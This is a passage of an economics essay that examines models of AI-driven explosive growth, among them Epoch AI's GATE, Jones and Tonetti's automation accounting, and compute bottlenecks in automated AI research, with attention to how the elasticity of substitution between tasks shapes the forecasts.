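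*GATE* gives only a thin basis for its starting share of 10 percent, and Benzell says he has no idea where the number comes from. Computing accounted for about 0.1 percent of world output by the 2000s, which the model can reproduce if AI and other software do a tenth of tasks. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo also estimated that automation changed the task content of production by about 10 percent between 1987 and 2017.

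The second step turns running compute into digital workers. A digital worker is the amount of AI that does as much of a task as one person would. The number on task i is the running compute given to the task, divided by the compute that one digital worker needs for it:

$$N_i=\frac{C_{I,i}}{R_i}$$

The requirement Rᵢ rises from 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the simplest task to 10²⁴ for the most complex, and is higher still if the training run was too small for the task. The model starts with 10²⁸ FLOP a year for running AI. If all of it went to tasks at the 10 percent mark, it would supply more than a trillion digital workers, compared with 3.6 billion human workers in the world. Given a large enough training run, it would supply about 20 billion at the 30 percent mark, about 300 million at the 50 percent mark, and only 10,000 at the hardest tasks. AI labour therefore far exceeds the saturation point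 on the first tasks but is scarce on the last ones. The formula for the next task's value assumes abundant AI labour, so it overstates the gain from late automation until the planner has built enough computers.

In the third step, human and digital workers together produce a labour composite, written Z here. On automated tasks the two simply add up, and on the other tasks there are only people:

$$Z=\left(\int_0^f (L_i+N_i)^{\rho}\,di+\int_f^1 L_i^{\,\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}$$

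The composite then combines with physical capital, K, and a fixed resource, F, such as land:

$$Y=A\,Z^{\,1-\alpha-\mu}K^{\alpha}F^{\mu}$$

By default, α is 0.35 and μ is zero, so land and natural resources have no effect unless the user changes μ. General productivity, A, stays constant. Doubling the labour composite raises output by 57 percent if capital stays the same, and by more as the planner adds capital.

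The parameter ρ, −0.65 by default, applies only among labour tasks. Labour and capital combine in Cobb-Douglas form, with an elasticity of 1, so a shortage of factories or robots cannot cap output the way a shortage of human tasks can. *GATE* also treats software-only AI as a perfect substitute for people in physical work, though Epoch AI's announcement of the model acknowledges that such work would probably need robots. Benzell and Fradkin consider this one of the model's weakest points because replacing today's equipment with robots could take as long as replacing the world's cars with electric ones.

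Finally, the user chooses between the ceiling formulas' two assumptions about displaced workers. By default, the workers spread evenly over the remaining tasks. In the alternative, they never move. *GATE* calls the first assumption relatively aggressive and the second extremely conservative. It offers no intermediate option because the planner would then have to consider which tasks AI will take over next when assigning workers, which would make the problem much harder to solve.

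### Growth at the default settings

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report results from a model they both worked on, Potlogea as an economist and Ho as a researcher at Epoch AI. At the model's default settings, annual growth of world output can exceed 20 percent when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent, the usual threshold for explosive growth, requires automating about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho conclude that the Baumol effect restrains growth less than they had expected.

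The production function alone explains a good part of this. Increasing the share of tasks automated from 10 to 30 percent, with unlimited AI labour on those tasks and free movement of workers, raises output by 51 percent before the planner adds any capital. That works out to growth of about 23 percent a year if the increase takes two years, or a little over 4 percent a year if it takes ten. The finding that growth exceeds 20 percent at 30 percent automation therefore depends at least as much on how fast automation rises in the model as on ρ.

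It gets there fast because the planner's optimal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, about 24 percent of world output and fifty times the $500 billion commitment for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. The planner invests this much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI do their work. Potlogea and Ho take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they say they don't know why actual investment is so much lower. The explanations they list include regulation, taxes, the cost of robots, and the possibility that investors can see something wrong with the model.

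That last possibility deserves more weight than they give it. The same simulation produces the growth and investment figures, so anyone who doubts that the world would put a quarter of its output into AI should also doubt that the automated share would rise so quickly.

The default run has world output growing by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho, two of the model's authors, call extremely unlikely. Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of growth above 20 percent that year at about one in a thousand, both before and after studying the model. Benzell reasons that people could do perhaps a quarter of all work remotely, that AI would have to take over all of it for growth to be that high, and that two years is too short to automate physical work or build up much new capital.

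Epoch AI's documentation describes the model's output as forecasts conditional on its assumptions, not the organisation's own predictions. It recommends using the model to study the general course of automation and considers the exact numbers much less reliable. The planner's choices come from a numerical search that can settle on a poor solution, so Epoch AI suggests changing the settings slightly to check whether a surprising result still holds.

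### Three frictions

To test whether more realistic assumptions would lower the model's growth predictions, Potlogea and Ho added three frictions at once. The first lowers the return the planner expects from research to a tenth of its true value, because companies that develop AI cannot capture all the benefits. The second makes the planner unsure how far automation can go, with a 50 percent chance that it stops at 30 percent of tasks. The third prevents displaced workers from moving. With all three, growth is 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, about as high as in the best years of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

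The third friction, which keeps workers from moving between tasks, is the only one that acts directly through σ. If workers can't move, raising the automated share of tasks from 10 to 40 percent increases output by at most 50 percent before any new capital is added, compared with 95 percent if they can. The other two frictions delay automation by reducing investment. Expecting less from research barely changes investment in 2025, but adding uncertainty lowers it from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, which is still far above any observed level.

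In this simulation, the planner fears that automation may stop at 30 percent, but *GATE* always makes full automation possible eventually because the model's purpose is to study the transition to it. Once AI passes 30 percent, the planner learns that automation does not stop there and invests accordingly. The simulation therefore shows that worry about permanent human tasks would not prevent explosive growth, but it does not test what would happen if some tasks actually stayed human.

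### How much ρ matters

Potlogea and Ho also say that much stricter bottlenecks than the default typically don't prevent a massive acceleration in the first five years. They cite an appendix to the *GATE* paper, but that appendix contains no simulations at other values of ρ. It gives a range of −5 to −0.2 and describes the default as an interpolation from published estimates of the capital–labour elasticity. Its one worked example sets ρ at −0.5 and makes a third of tasks unlimited, which multiplies output by 2.25. Elsewhere, the paper includes a warning that extreme values of ρ can make the calculations unstable.

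The production function gives some idea of what such simulations might show. The next table gives its output across the range in the appendix, assuming unlimited AI labour on automated tasks and no new capital. Output is shown as a multiple of its level when 10 percent of tasks are automated.

| ρ | σ | Displaced workers | 30% automated | 50% automated | 70% automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.17 | stay | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.15 |
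| −5 | 0.17 | move | 1.22 | 1.58 | 2.36 |
| −0.65 | 0.61 | stay | 1.29 | 1.80 | 3.00 |
| −0.65 | 0.61 | move | 1.51 | 2.64 | 6.13 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | stay | 2.26 | 6.76 | 35.5 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | move | 2.66 | 9.90 | 72.6 |

Even at ρ = −5, growth can accelerate substantially if displaced workers move to tasks that aren't yet automated. Raising automation from 10 to 30 percent of tasks would then increase output by 22 percent, or about 10 percent a year over two years. If workers don't move, the same step adds only 3 percent, and automating 70 percent of tasks adds 15 percent. More capital would raise these figures somewhat, but human tasks would still limit output. The claim that stricter bottlenecks rarely matter is plausible for growth near full automation, where the human bottleneck disappears at any ρ. It looks wrong for the growth that *GATE* produces at 30 or 40 percent automation, unless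 displaced workers find other work quickly.

### Objections from both sides

Benzell and Fradkin tried the online version and could not get it to produce a future without a takeoff. Even with the most pessimistic setting it accepts for the compute needed to reach full automation, world growth hit 10 percent in 2030. When they reduced the compute gap between the first and last automated tasks from 55 to 40 percent of its maximum, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. Nobody knows the true size of that gap, so they were wary of a model so sensitive to it.

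Benzell objects most strongly to how the model handles saving. The model's planner decides how much the world invests based on its preference for present over future consumption, but actual investment depends on many people and governments with different aims. People who expect to be rich soon may save less. Full automation would also shift all income to the owners of capital, who may save more or less than workers do. Benzell would rather let users set the saving rate, as he had suggested to one of the developers a year earlier.

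Other critics find *GATE* too cautious. In the model, general productivity never rises, so AI can do more work but cannot invent a better factory or a new drug. The model also leaves out the possibility, which some AI researchers take seriously, that AI could improve its own software very quickly without much more hardware or a much larger economy. Potlogea and Ho argue that the criticism from both directions supports a middle position, in which explosive growth is neither almost certain nor almost impossible. They also warn that adding bottlenecks until the growth rates look normal would force the model to give a desired answer. The warning is fair, but criticism from both directions does not establish the middle position, because critics on each side can be right about different omissions and the resulting errors may not cancel.

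The objection most relevant to σ is that *GATE* gives every pair of tasks the same elasticity. Benzell doubts that anyone could estimate how well trimming a hedge substitutes for pouring a latte. He suspects that most pairs of tasks are fairly good substitutes and that a minority of close complements will hold the economy back. *GATE* lists its single, constant ρ as a limitation and says the true relation between human and AI labour is likely to be more complex and to change over time. Benzell advises users to set ρ well below the default until a model can represent such a relation, because the few tasks that nothing else can replace will determine how much the others are worth.

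## Growth over time while some tasks remain human

*GATE*'s growth rates depend heavily on how quickly its planner automates tasks. A simpler approach is to fix the pace of automation and calculate the growth that follows. This shows how fast machines would have to take over human work to produce a given growth rate, and how much that pace depends on σ.

### Growth from a steady pace of automation

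Suppose machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti call x the automation rate. If x is 2 percent, machines take over two tasks in a year when people do 100, and one in a year when people do 50. The human share of tasks, 1 − f, therefore shrinks at the rate x.

If AI labour is abundant and displaced workers move freely, output is (1/(1 − f)) raised to the power 1/(1 − σ), as before. Taking logarithms and then the change over time gives the growth rate:

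$$\ln Y=-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}\,\ln(1-f)\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad g=\frac{x}{1-\sigma}$$

With x at 2 percent, output grows by about 2.9 percent a year at σ = 0.3, 4 percent at σ = 0.5 and 5 percent at σ = 0.6. Workforce growth and any improvement in how well people do their remaining tasks add to these rates. If displaced workers cannot move, these rates are multiplied by σ, which reduces them to 0.9, 2 and 3 percent.

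The formula also works in reverse. Over a whole year, output rises by the factor (1/(1 − x)) to the power 1/(1 − σ), so each growth rate requires a particular x:

| Annual growth of output | x needed at σ = 0.3 | x needed at σ = 0.5 | x needed at σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 6.5% | 4.7% | 3.7% |
| 30% | 17% | 12% | 10% |
| 100% | 38% | 29% | 24% |

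(Multiplying 30 percent by 1 − σ gives slightly higher values, 21 percent at σ = 0.3 and 12 percent at σ = 0.6, because continuous growth at 30 percent compounds to 35 percent over a year.)

A decade of explosive growth, at 30 percent a year, would leave people with about 16 percent of their present tasks if σ = 0.3, or 35 percent if σ = 0.6. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the rate of automation, x, has averaged about 1.7 percent a year in the US private business sector since 1950. Growth of 30 percent would therefore require automation at six to ten times the historical pace, depending on σ.

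Growth instead accelerates if machines take over a constant number of tasks each year. Suppose they automate 1 percent of all tasks a year and σ is 0.5. When people still do half of the tasks, x is 2 percent and output grows by 4 percent a year. When people do a tenth of them, x is 10 percent and output grows by 20 percent a year. This is one way to understand Jones's claim that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the bottleneck tasks.

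The formula also holds when AI labour is limited. Aghion, Jones and Jones derived it for an economy with an ordinary stock of machines, in which each machine and each worker can do a fixed amount of any task open to them. Automation spreads machines over more tasks, which lowers output, and concentrates workers on fewer tasks, which raises it. As f approaches 1, the first effect becomes negligible, since going from 98 to 99 percent of tasks automated barely reduces the number of machines per task but doubles the labour on each remaining human task. The economy settles into steady growth at x/(1 − σ), with capital's share of income constant.

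Jones and Tonetti have a more general version. Output per worker in their model is

$$\frac{Y}{L}=A\,s_L^{\,\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

where s_L is labour's share of income and A is the effective productivity of labour. The growth rate of A is the sum of x/(1 − σ), the rate at which people get better at their tasks, and growth in productivity from other sources. (This holds exactly if people are equally productive at all their tasks.) As long as labour's share stays constant, output per worker grows at the same rate as A.

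### If some tasks stay human for good

If x is constant, the human share of tasks approaches zero but never reaches it. Jones and Tonetti also consider an economy where some tasks stay human forever and one where machines take over the last human task at a definite date.

Their examples of tasks that may stay human for decades include looking after a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If even a few tasks like these stay human permanently, growth must eventually slow to the rate at which people improve at them, though that could take a long time. In the following table, people start with 100 tasks, AI labour is abundant, workers move freely and σ is 0.5. Each year, machines start doing a tenth of the human tasks that they will ever be able to do.

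| Year | Human tasks left, if 5 are permanent | Growth over the next year | Human tasks left, if none are permanent | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 22% | 100 | 23% |
| 10 | 38 | 20% | 35 | 23% |
| 20 | 17 | 16% | 12 | 23% |
| 30 | 9.0 | 10% | 4.2 | 23% |
| 40 | 6.4 | 5% | 1.5 | 23% |
| 50 | 5.5 | 2% | 0.5 | 23% |

If 5% of tasks always require humans, the boom eventually ends, but it is barely slower in the first decade, and output still reaches 400 times its starting level. Tasks that will never be automated, as some people believe of teaching kindergarten, therefore limit growth in the distant future. They have little effect on growth in the 2030s unless they make up a large part of the economy.

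If machines take over every task, including making more machines, labour no longer limits output, which becomes proportional to the capital stock. For example, if an economy invests 20 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year, and produces 40 cents of output a year per dollar of capital, its capital stock grows by 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year. Doubling the machines' productivity raises growth to 11 percent, and doubling it again raises growth to 27 percent. When extra output also pays for research that improves the machines, the model can have a finite-time singularity, meaning that output becomes infinite at a finite date. No real economy could do that, so the result shows only that nothing in the model stops the acceleration.

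When the human share vanishes gradually, growth depends on how fast it does so. A constant x gives steady growth, as in the right-hand half of the table, and a rising x gives accelerating growth. Jones and Tonetti constructed examples both with and without a singularity.

### Steady growth in the past

In 2024 Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu explained how automation could continue for so long without a lasting acceleration in US growth. They added steadily improving machines to the framework of Aghion and colleagues. If further automation and cheaper machines balance each other, growth and the capital share can both stay constant even though people still do many tasks.

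Suppose all machines are equally productive, σ is 0.5, and the automated share of tasks rises from 50 to 50.5 percent in a year. Spreading the same machines over 1 percent more tasks lowers the effective productivity of capital by 2 percent. To balance this, the machines must become 2 percent more productive that year.

In 2021, William Nordhaus instead looked for signs in economic data that a singularity was approaching. He mainly asked whether information technology can substitute for ordinary inputs well enough for its falling price to drive growth ever higher. If it can, productivity growth should be speeding up, capital should be taking a growing share of income, and computers and software should be making up more of the capital stock. Most of his tests came out negative, including the one for faster productivity growth. Capital's share of income and the share of computers and software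 in the capital stock were rising, but so slowly that at recent trends they would take on the order of a century to reach the levels he associated with a singularity.

The tests are good evidence that no acceleration had begun, but weaker evidence about whether one could begin later. Capital's share of income is a particularly uncertain guide when tasks are complements. In Jones and Tonetti's main simulations, where the share of tasks done by humans gradually falls to zero, capital's share stays at around 36 or 37 percent while growth accelerates. Labour's share also stays steady, though it comes from fewer and fewer tasks.

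### What past growth implies about machines

To put numbers on the future, Jones and Tonetti first worked out how much automation contributed to growth in the past. They split growth in total factor productivity, or TFP, into two parts:

$$\text{TFP growth}=\underbrace{z+h}_{\text{baseline}}+\underbrace{s_K\,(k-h)}_{\text{machine advantage}}$$

Here h and k are the rates at which people and machines get better at their tasks, z is productivity growth from other sources such as better products, and s_K is capital's share of income. The second part is the extra growth from using machines, which improve faster than people, on some of the tasks.

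In the US private business sector, the effective productivity of labour, calculated from output per worker and labour's share with σ at 0.3, grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1950 to 2023. Automation at 1.7 percent a year contributed 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 percentage points, which leaves −0.1 points for the baseline. TFP still grew by 1.2 percent a year, so the machine advantage must account for all of that growth. Given that capital's share averaged 35 percent, Jones and Tonetti conclude that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. In the computer industry, the difference was at least 9.5 points.

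These are bounds because Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks firms automate used at least as much labour as the average human task. They justify this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as long calculations, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking.

They also calculated what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving at the same rate. At least 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, compared with its actual 42 percent in 2023, because the machines' tasks would have become extremely cheap. The estimate of lost growth is 57 percent at σ = 0.1 and 134 percent at σ = 0.5, where a figure above 100 means productivity would have fallen. The exact number isn't reliable, but at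 each of these values of σ, most growth came from giving machines new tasks, and little came from improving machines at the tasks they had in 1950.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then built a growth model in which automation speeds itself up. The economy spends a fixed fraction of output on research. Research produces ideas that improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and the research budget. Research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so a task automated in one is also automated in the other. The simulations start in 2020, with σ at 0.3.

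In the version that continues past trends in the business sector, growth of income per person rises from about 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060 incomes are 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth. The results for the next 75 years are almost the same whether machines eventually take over every task, all but 3 percent, or all but a share that shrinks to nothing.

The other version assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6 percent in 2030 and reaches 9.6 percent in 2040, when income per person is about 2.4 times what the old trend would give. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks must stay human.

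Jones and Tonetti regard the two versions as extremes and expect something in between. The faster version starts with growth of 4.2 percent in 2020, about double the actual trend. Its dates are best read as the number of years after machines across the economy begin to improve at the speed it assumes. These would have to include the machines used in hospitals, kitchens and building sites, which have not improved as fast as computer chips.

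To match past growth, Jones and Tonetti set productivity growth from other sources at −0.6 percent a year and let this drag fade slowly to zero. Its complete removal would raise growth by 0.6 points even without AI. This matters more for the slower version because its simulated growth rate rises by only about half a point by 2075. The fading drag could account for much of that increase, depending on how quickly it fades.

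### The index of increasing returns

Whether growth in this model eventually explodes depends on Φ (phi), an index of how strongly growth reinforces itself. More output funds more research, and the resulting ideas raise output again. In the long run, each percentage point of growth in total output leads to Φ percentage points of growth in output per person.

Population grows by 1 percent a year in the model, so the steady growth rate of total output, G, satisfies G = ΦG + 1. In the business-sector version, Φ is 0.95, so total output grows by 20 percent a year and output per person by 19 percent. Per-person growth would be 9 percent if Φ were 0.9, and 1 percent if Φ were 0.5. If Φ is 1 or more, as in the computer version, where it is 2.06, no steady rate satisfies the equation and growth keeps accelerating.

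Jones and Tonetti calculate the index as

$$\Phi=\frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}\left(\theta_h+\frac{s_K}{1-s_K}\,\theta_k\right)$$

The first factor is one third because new ideas get harder to find, so research spending has to grow by 3 percent for the stock of ideas to grow by 1 percent. In the brackets, θₕ and θₖ are the percentages by which a 1 percent increase in ideas improves people and machines at their tasks. θₕ is 0.5 in both versions, while θₖ is 4.13 in the business-sector version and 9.96 in the computer version. The long-run capital share, s_K, is about 0.36, which gives machines a weight of 0.57. The business-sector version therefore has Φ = (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13)/3, or about 0.95.

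The elasticity is easier to see in an approximation that Jones and Tonetti also give:

$$\Phi\approx\frac{h+x/(1-\sigma)}{g_Y}$$

The top line is the growth in output per worker from people improving and from automation, and g_Y is the current growth of total output, which they put at 3 percent. The values in the following table are calculated from this approximation, with h held at 0.5 percent and g_Y at 3 percent.

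| σ | Half the business-sector rate (x = 0.85%) | Business-sector rate (x = 1.7%) | Computer-industry rate (x = 4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.30 | 2.83 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 1.58 | 3.50 |

At the business-sector automation rate, the model eventually reaches steady growth if σ is 0.3, but a singularity if σ is 0.5. At half that rate, it eventually reaches steady growth even if σ is 0.6.

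These figures are not forecasts from the full model, because changing σ would require recalibrating the rest of it to fit past growth. An earlier version shows roughly how recalibration affects the result. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, slides from a January conference, Jones and Tonetti (2026) used σ = 0.5 and estimated that machines improved 6.2 percentage points a year faster than people. The resulting Φ was 1.40, slightly above the 1.30 in the table.

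Although that version ends in a singularity, its near-term output is similar to that at σ = 0.3. Output is 4 percent above trend in 2040 and 19 percent above it in 2060, compared with 13 percent in 2060 in the later version. Crossing the threshold at Φ = 1 therefore appears to change income in 2060 by only about 5 percent, though the comparison is rough because other settings may have changed between the two drafts.

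Acceleration takes a long time when growth starts low. A simple equation in which growth rises with income puts the singularity 1/((Φ − 1)g) years away, where g is the starting growth rate. For the January version, this gives 1/(0.40 × 0.014), or 178 years. For the later computer version, it gives 23 years, though the full simulation of that version takes about 40. Whether a model contains a singularity is therefore a poor guide to its predictions for the next few decades.

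### How reliable are the automation rates?

The weakest part of this work is the measurement of x. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to list and label tasks, then calculated x by comparing each industry's automated share at intervals of about a decade. They call this a "heroic measurement" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary.

If the true automation rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate, the machine advantage in the business sector falls from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. For software it becomes −1.0, so the calculation no longer shows that machines improved faster than people. The baseline rises from −0.1 to 1.1 percent a year, nearly as much as total TFP growth. Almost the whole account of past growth therefore depends on ChatGPT's estimate, which nobody has checked against independent records.

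The estimates may be too high. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose by introspection. If the baseline is −0.1 percent, productivity from other sources must have fallen by 0.6 percent a year, or by about a third between 1950 and 2023. At σ = 0.5, the baseline is −0.9 percent and the fall is nearly two thirds. Jones and Tonetti mention that resource allocation may have worsened or that people may have become worse at their tasks, but declines that large are hard to believe.

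A lower automation rate would remove the puzzle. If productivity from other sources stayed flat and σ is 0.3, x would be about 1.3 percent a year and machines would have improved roughly 2 points a year faster than people. The instructions given to ChatGPT could have pushed the estimate up, because they required every listed task to exist both in 1950 and today. The lists may therefore leave out work that people have taken on since then.

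σ and x cannot be estimated separately from past growth, because the accounting depends on them mainly through x/(1 − σ). In the January slides, halving x at σ = 0.5 gives exactly the same results, in every industry shown, as keeping x and setting σ to zero, because x/(1 − σ) is the same in both cases. A forecaster who prefers a higher σ than Jones and Tonetti should therefore also consider a lower past automation rate. Combining the higher σ with their estimate of x implies faster past growth than the economy had, unless something else held growth back.

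### Forecasts for the next 15 years

Korinek and colleagues also assume a low elasticity in Anthropic's scenarios for 2030. They set σ at 0.5 between all pieces of work, even between a contract review done by AI and one done by a person. By 2030, AI raises GDP by 1.6 percent in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent in the substantial one and 32 percent in the extreme one, where annual growth reaches 15 percent. Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios. About 10 percent of the US adults surveyed had expectations in line with the extreme scenario, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an online version of the model.

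The extreme scenario shows how much x/(1 − σ) can overstate growth when AI labour is not abundant. By the start of 2030, AI has automated 27 percent of the work that people did in 2024, and the paper's adoption curves imply that it is then automating the remaining work at about 16 percent a year. If AI labour were abundant and workers could move freely, this rate would produce annual growth of more than 30 percent at σ = 0.5. The model produces half that, partly because AI makes each automated task only about 55 percent cheaper, capital is limited, and many displaced workers are still looking for jobs.

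Research adds very little in these scenarios. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, because extra research takes decades to have its full effect. Korinek and colleagues leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, so their model cannot produce a singularity. They also leave out robots and rapid progress in physical work, which is largely why their scenarios stop at 2030.

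In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas argue that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and that 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline. They expect AI's abilities to keep rising very fast, but argue that double-digit growth also requires several other things to go right at the same time.

One requirement is fast automation across the whole economy. Another is that people keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce. This second requirement is the most closely related to σ, because when σ is low, spending moves towards goods that still need human work or scarce materials. Firms must also invest and find buyers for the extra output, AI must not cause cyber incidents that destroy much of the gain, and automated research must greatly speed up technological progress. A forecaster could accept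 a high σ and still agree with Moll and Imas because they doubt that one of the other requirements will be met.

Moll and Imas recommend thinking about how rich people will be before thinking about growth rates. Income doubles in 15 years if it grows by 4.7 percent a year. At 16.6 percent a year, it increases tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30. At σ = 0.3, doubling income in 15 years would require machines to take over about 3.2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, nearly twice Jones and Tonetti's historical estimate. Moll and Imas contrast their baseline with predictions from people in the AI industry, including one of 10 to 15 percent annual growth from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. At the same σ, that growth would require machines to take over about 6 to 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

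Moll and Imas have bet money that US GDP per person will grow less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. Winning would be evidence against the most dramatic predictions but only weak evidence for their own baseline, since growth of 8 or 12 percent a year would also win the bet.

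## Bottlenecks in automated research

A bottleneck in making goods limits current output, but a bottleneck in research also delays the inventions that would let machines take over more tasks, which slows every later step of the feedback loop between research and automation. Jones and Tonetti assume that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so they use one elasticity for both. But drug companies wait for clinical trials and AI companies wait for computers to finish experiments, and hotels and construction firms have no equivalent delays. The elasticity between research tasks could therefore be higher or lower than the elasticity between tasks in the rest of the economy, and needs to be estimated from separate evidence.

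How much bottlenecks in research matter depends on what faster research could achieve by itself. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one unless machines also took over production.

### An idea production function

Economists describe research with a production function whose output is new ideas:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A}=\zeta\,A^{\phi-1}R^{\lambda},\qquad R=\left(\int_0^1 R_i^{\,\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}$$

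A is the level of technology, and the left side is its growth rate. R is research effort, a CES function of the amounts Rᵢ of the separate research tasks, and ζ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each percentage gain in technology is harder than the last. λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work.

Suppose half of a drug laboratory's work is thinking, such as reading papers and designing molecules, and the other half is running experiments. If σ is 0.5 and AI supplies unlimited thinking while the number of experiments stays the same, research effort doubles and can rise no further. With λ at 1, technology grows twice as fast at first, but this doesn't last if φ is below 1. Using Jones and Tonetti's value of one third for λ/(1 − φ), technology ends up about 26 percent above its old path and then grows at its old rate.

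The arithmetic is the same if the scarce input is human judgement, such as deciding which problem deserves a year's work. But better AI could take over that judgement, while it couldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

Aghion, Jones and Jones put a CES function over research tasks into their 2019 chapter and let machines gradually take over those tasks. The result resembles the one for goods. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human research tasks each year and the number of researchers grows at rate n, technology eventually grows at

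$$g_A=\frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}\left(n+\frac{x}{1-\sigma}\right)$$

Without automation, growth would eventually fall to zero once the number of researchers stopped rising. With x at 2 percent, a constant number of researchers and the same value of one third, technology grows by about 1.3 percent a year at σ = 0.5 and just under 1 percent at σ = 0.3. Automation can replace population growth as the source of new research effort, even though the tasks are complements. If machines do every research task, research effort rises with the number of machines, and the model can have a finite-time singularity unless ideas get harder to find too quickly.

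### How much faster a laboratory could work

One of the chapter's authors later calculated what AI could do for a single laboratory or research field. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, assumes a fixed budget, which the laboratory divides between people and machines so as to make progress as fast as possible. If machines become m times as productive and people keep only a fraction q of their present research tasks, the pace of progress rises at first by the factor

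$$\left(\frac{1-q(1-f)}{f}\,s\,m^{-(1-\sigma)}+q\,(1-s)\right)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

f is the share of research tasks that machines do beforehand, and s is their share of research spending. As m grows without limit, the first term goes to zero, leaving (1/(q(1 − s))) to the power 1/(1 − σ). This is the second ceiling formula, because the laboratory can move its money to whatever remains scarce.

Jones sets s at one third because labour receives about two thirds of research spending in official statistics. His main examples use σ = 0.5, and the table also includes two other values.

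| Tasks on which machines become unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines already do | 1.3 | 1.44 | 1.7 |
| Everything machines already do | 1.8 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| The same, plus 25% of human research tasks | 2.7 | 4 | 8 |
| The same, plus 50% of human research tasks | 4.8 | 9 | 27 |
| The same, plus 90% of human research tasks | 48 | 225 | 3,375 |

The top row is there because much laboratory equipment is not AI. Non-labour spending also includes microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings, which a more intelligent computer does not directly improve.

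Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold. At σ = 0.5, this requires machines to take over slightly more than half of human research tasks, even if the machines are arbitrarily productive. If they take over 60 percent, they must become roughly 100 times as productive, and if they take over 80 percent, roughly 10 times as productive. If machines do half of the tasks at the start and then take over the rest without becoming more productive, progress becomes only 2.25 times as fast.

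Jones bases his value of σ mainly on a study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor in 2019, which estimated research production functions for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Tasks were complements in all of them, and the median estimate corresponds to σ = 0.5. But the estimates come from differences among the people who did the research. They measure how well a strong colleague makes up for a weak one, not how well plentiful analysis makes up for scarce experiments, so 0.5 is only a reasonable guess for AI.

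Jones's other evidence is that some research tasks have already become far cheaper without a similar jump in overall progress. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, transformed one step of drug design but did not speed up the whole process much. Jones also points out that faster research in some fields faces a second bottleneck, the Baumol effect in the wider economy.

An acceleration far short of tenfold would still matter. If productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards would be about 50 times as high after 150 years, instead of about 15 times.

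### When computing power is the scarce input

Jones expects the largest gains in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design. AI research looks like one of these fields, but testing its ideas takes a lot of computing power. Forecasters disagree about whether limited computing power would stop a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without additional hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists limits on computing power and data among the factors that could slow it.

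Epoch AI argued for a bottleneck using an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital, taken from US manufacturing. Tom Davidson, who built the takeoff model, replied in a Forethought research note, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He starts from a CES function with equal weights on compute and cognitive labour (thinking by people or AI). The published estimates he considers put the elasticity, σ, between about 0.45 and 0.87, the same range that Erdil and Besiroglu cite.

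The next table shows how much faster AI software would improve if compute stayed fixed. The last column shows the results when his weights are changed so that compute accounts for two thirds of research spending.

| σ | ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the cognitive labour | Maximum pace | Maximum pace if compute is two thirds of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 3.8 | 4 | 2.3 |
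| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | 13 | 102 | 15 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 1 | 0 | 32 | none | none |

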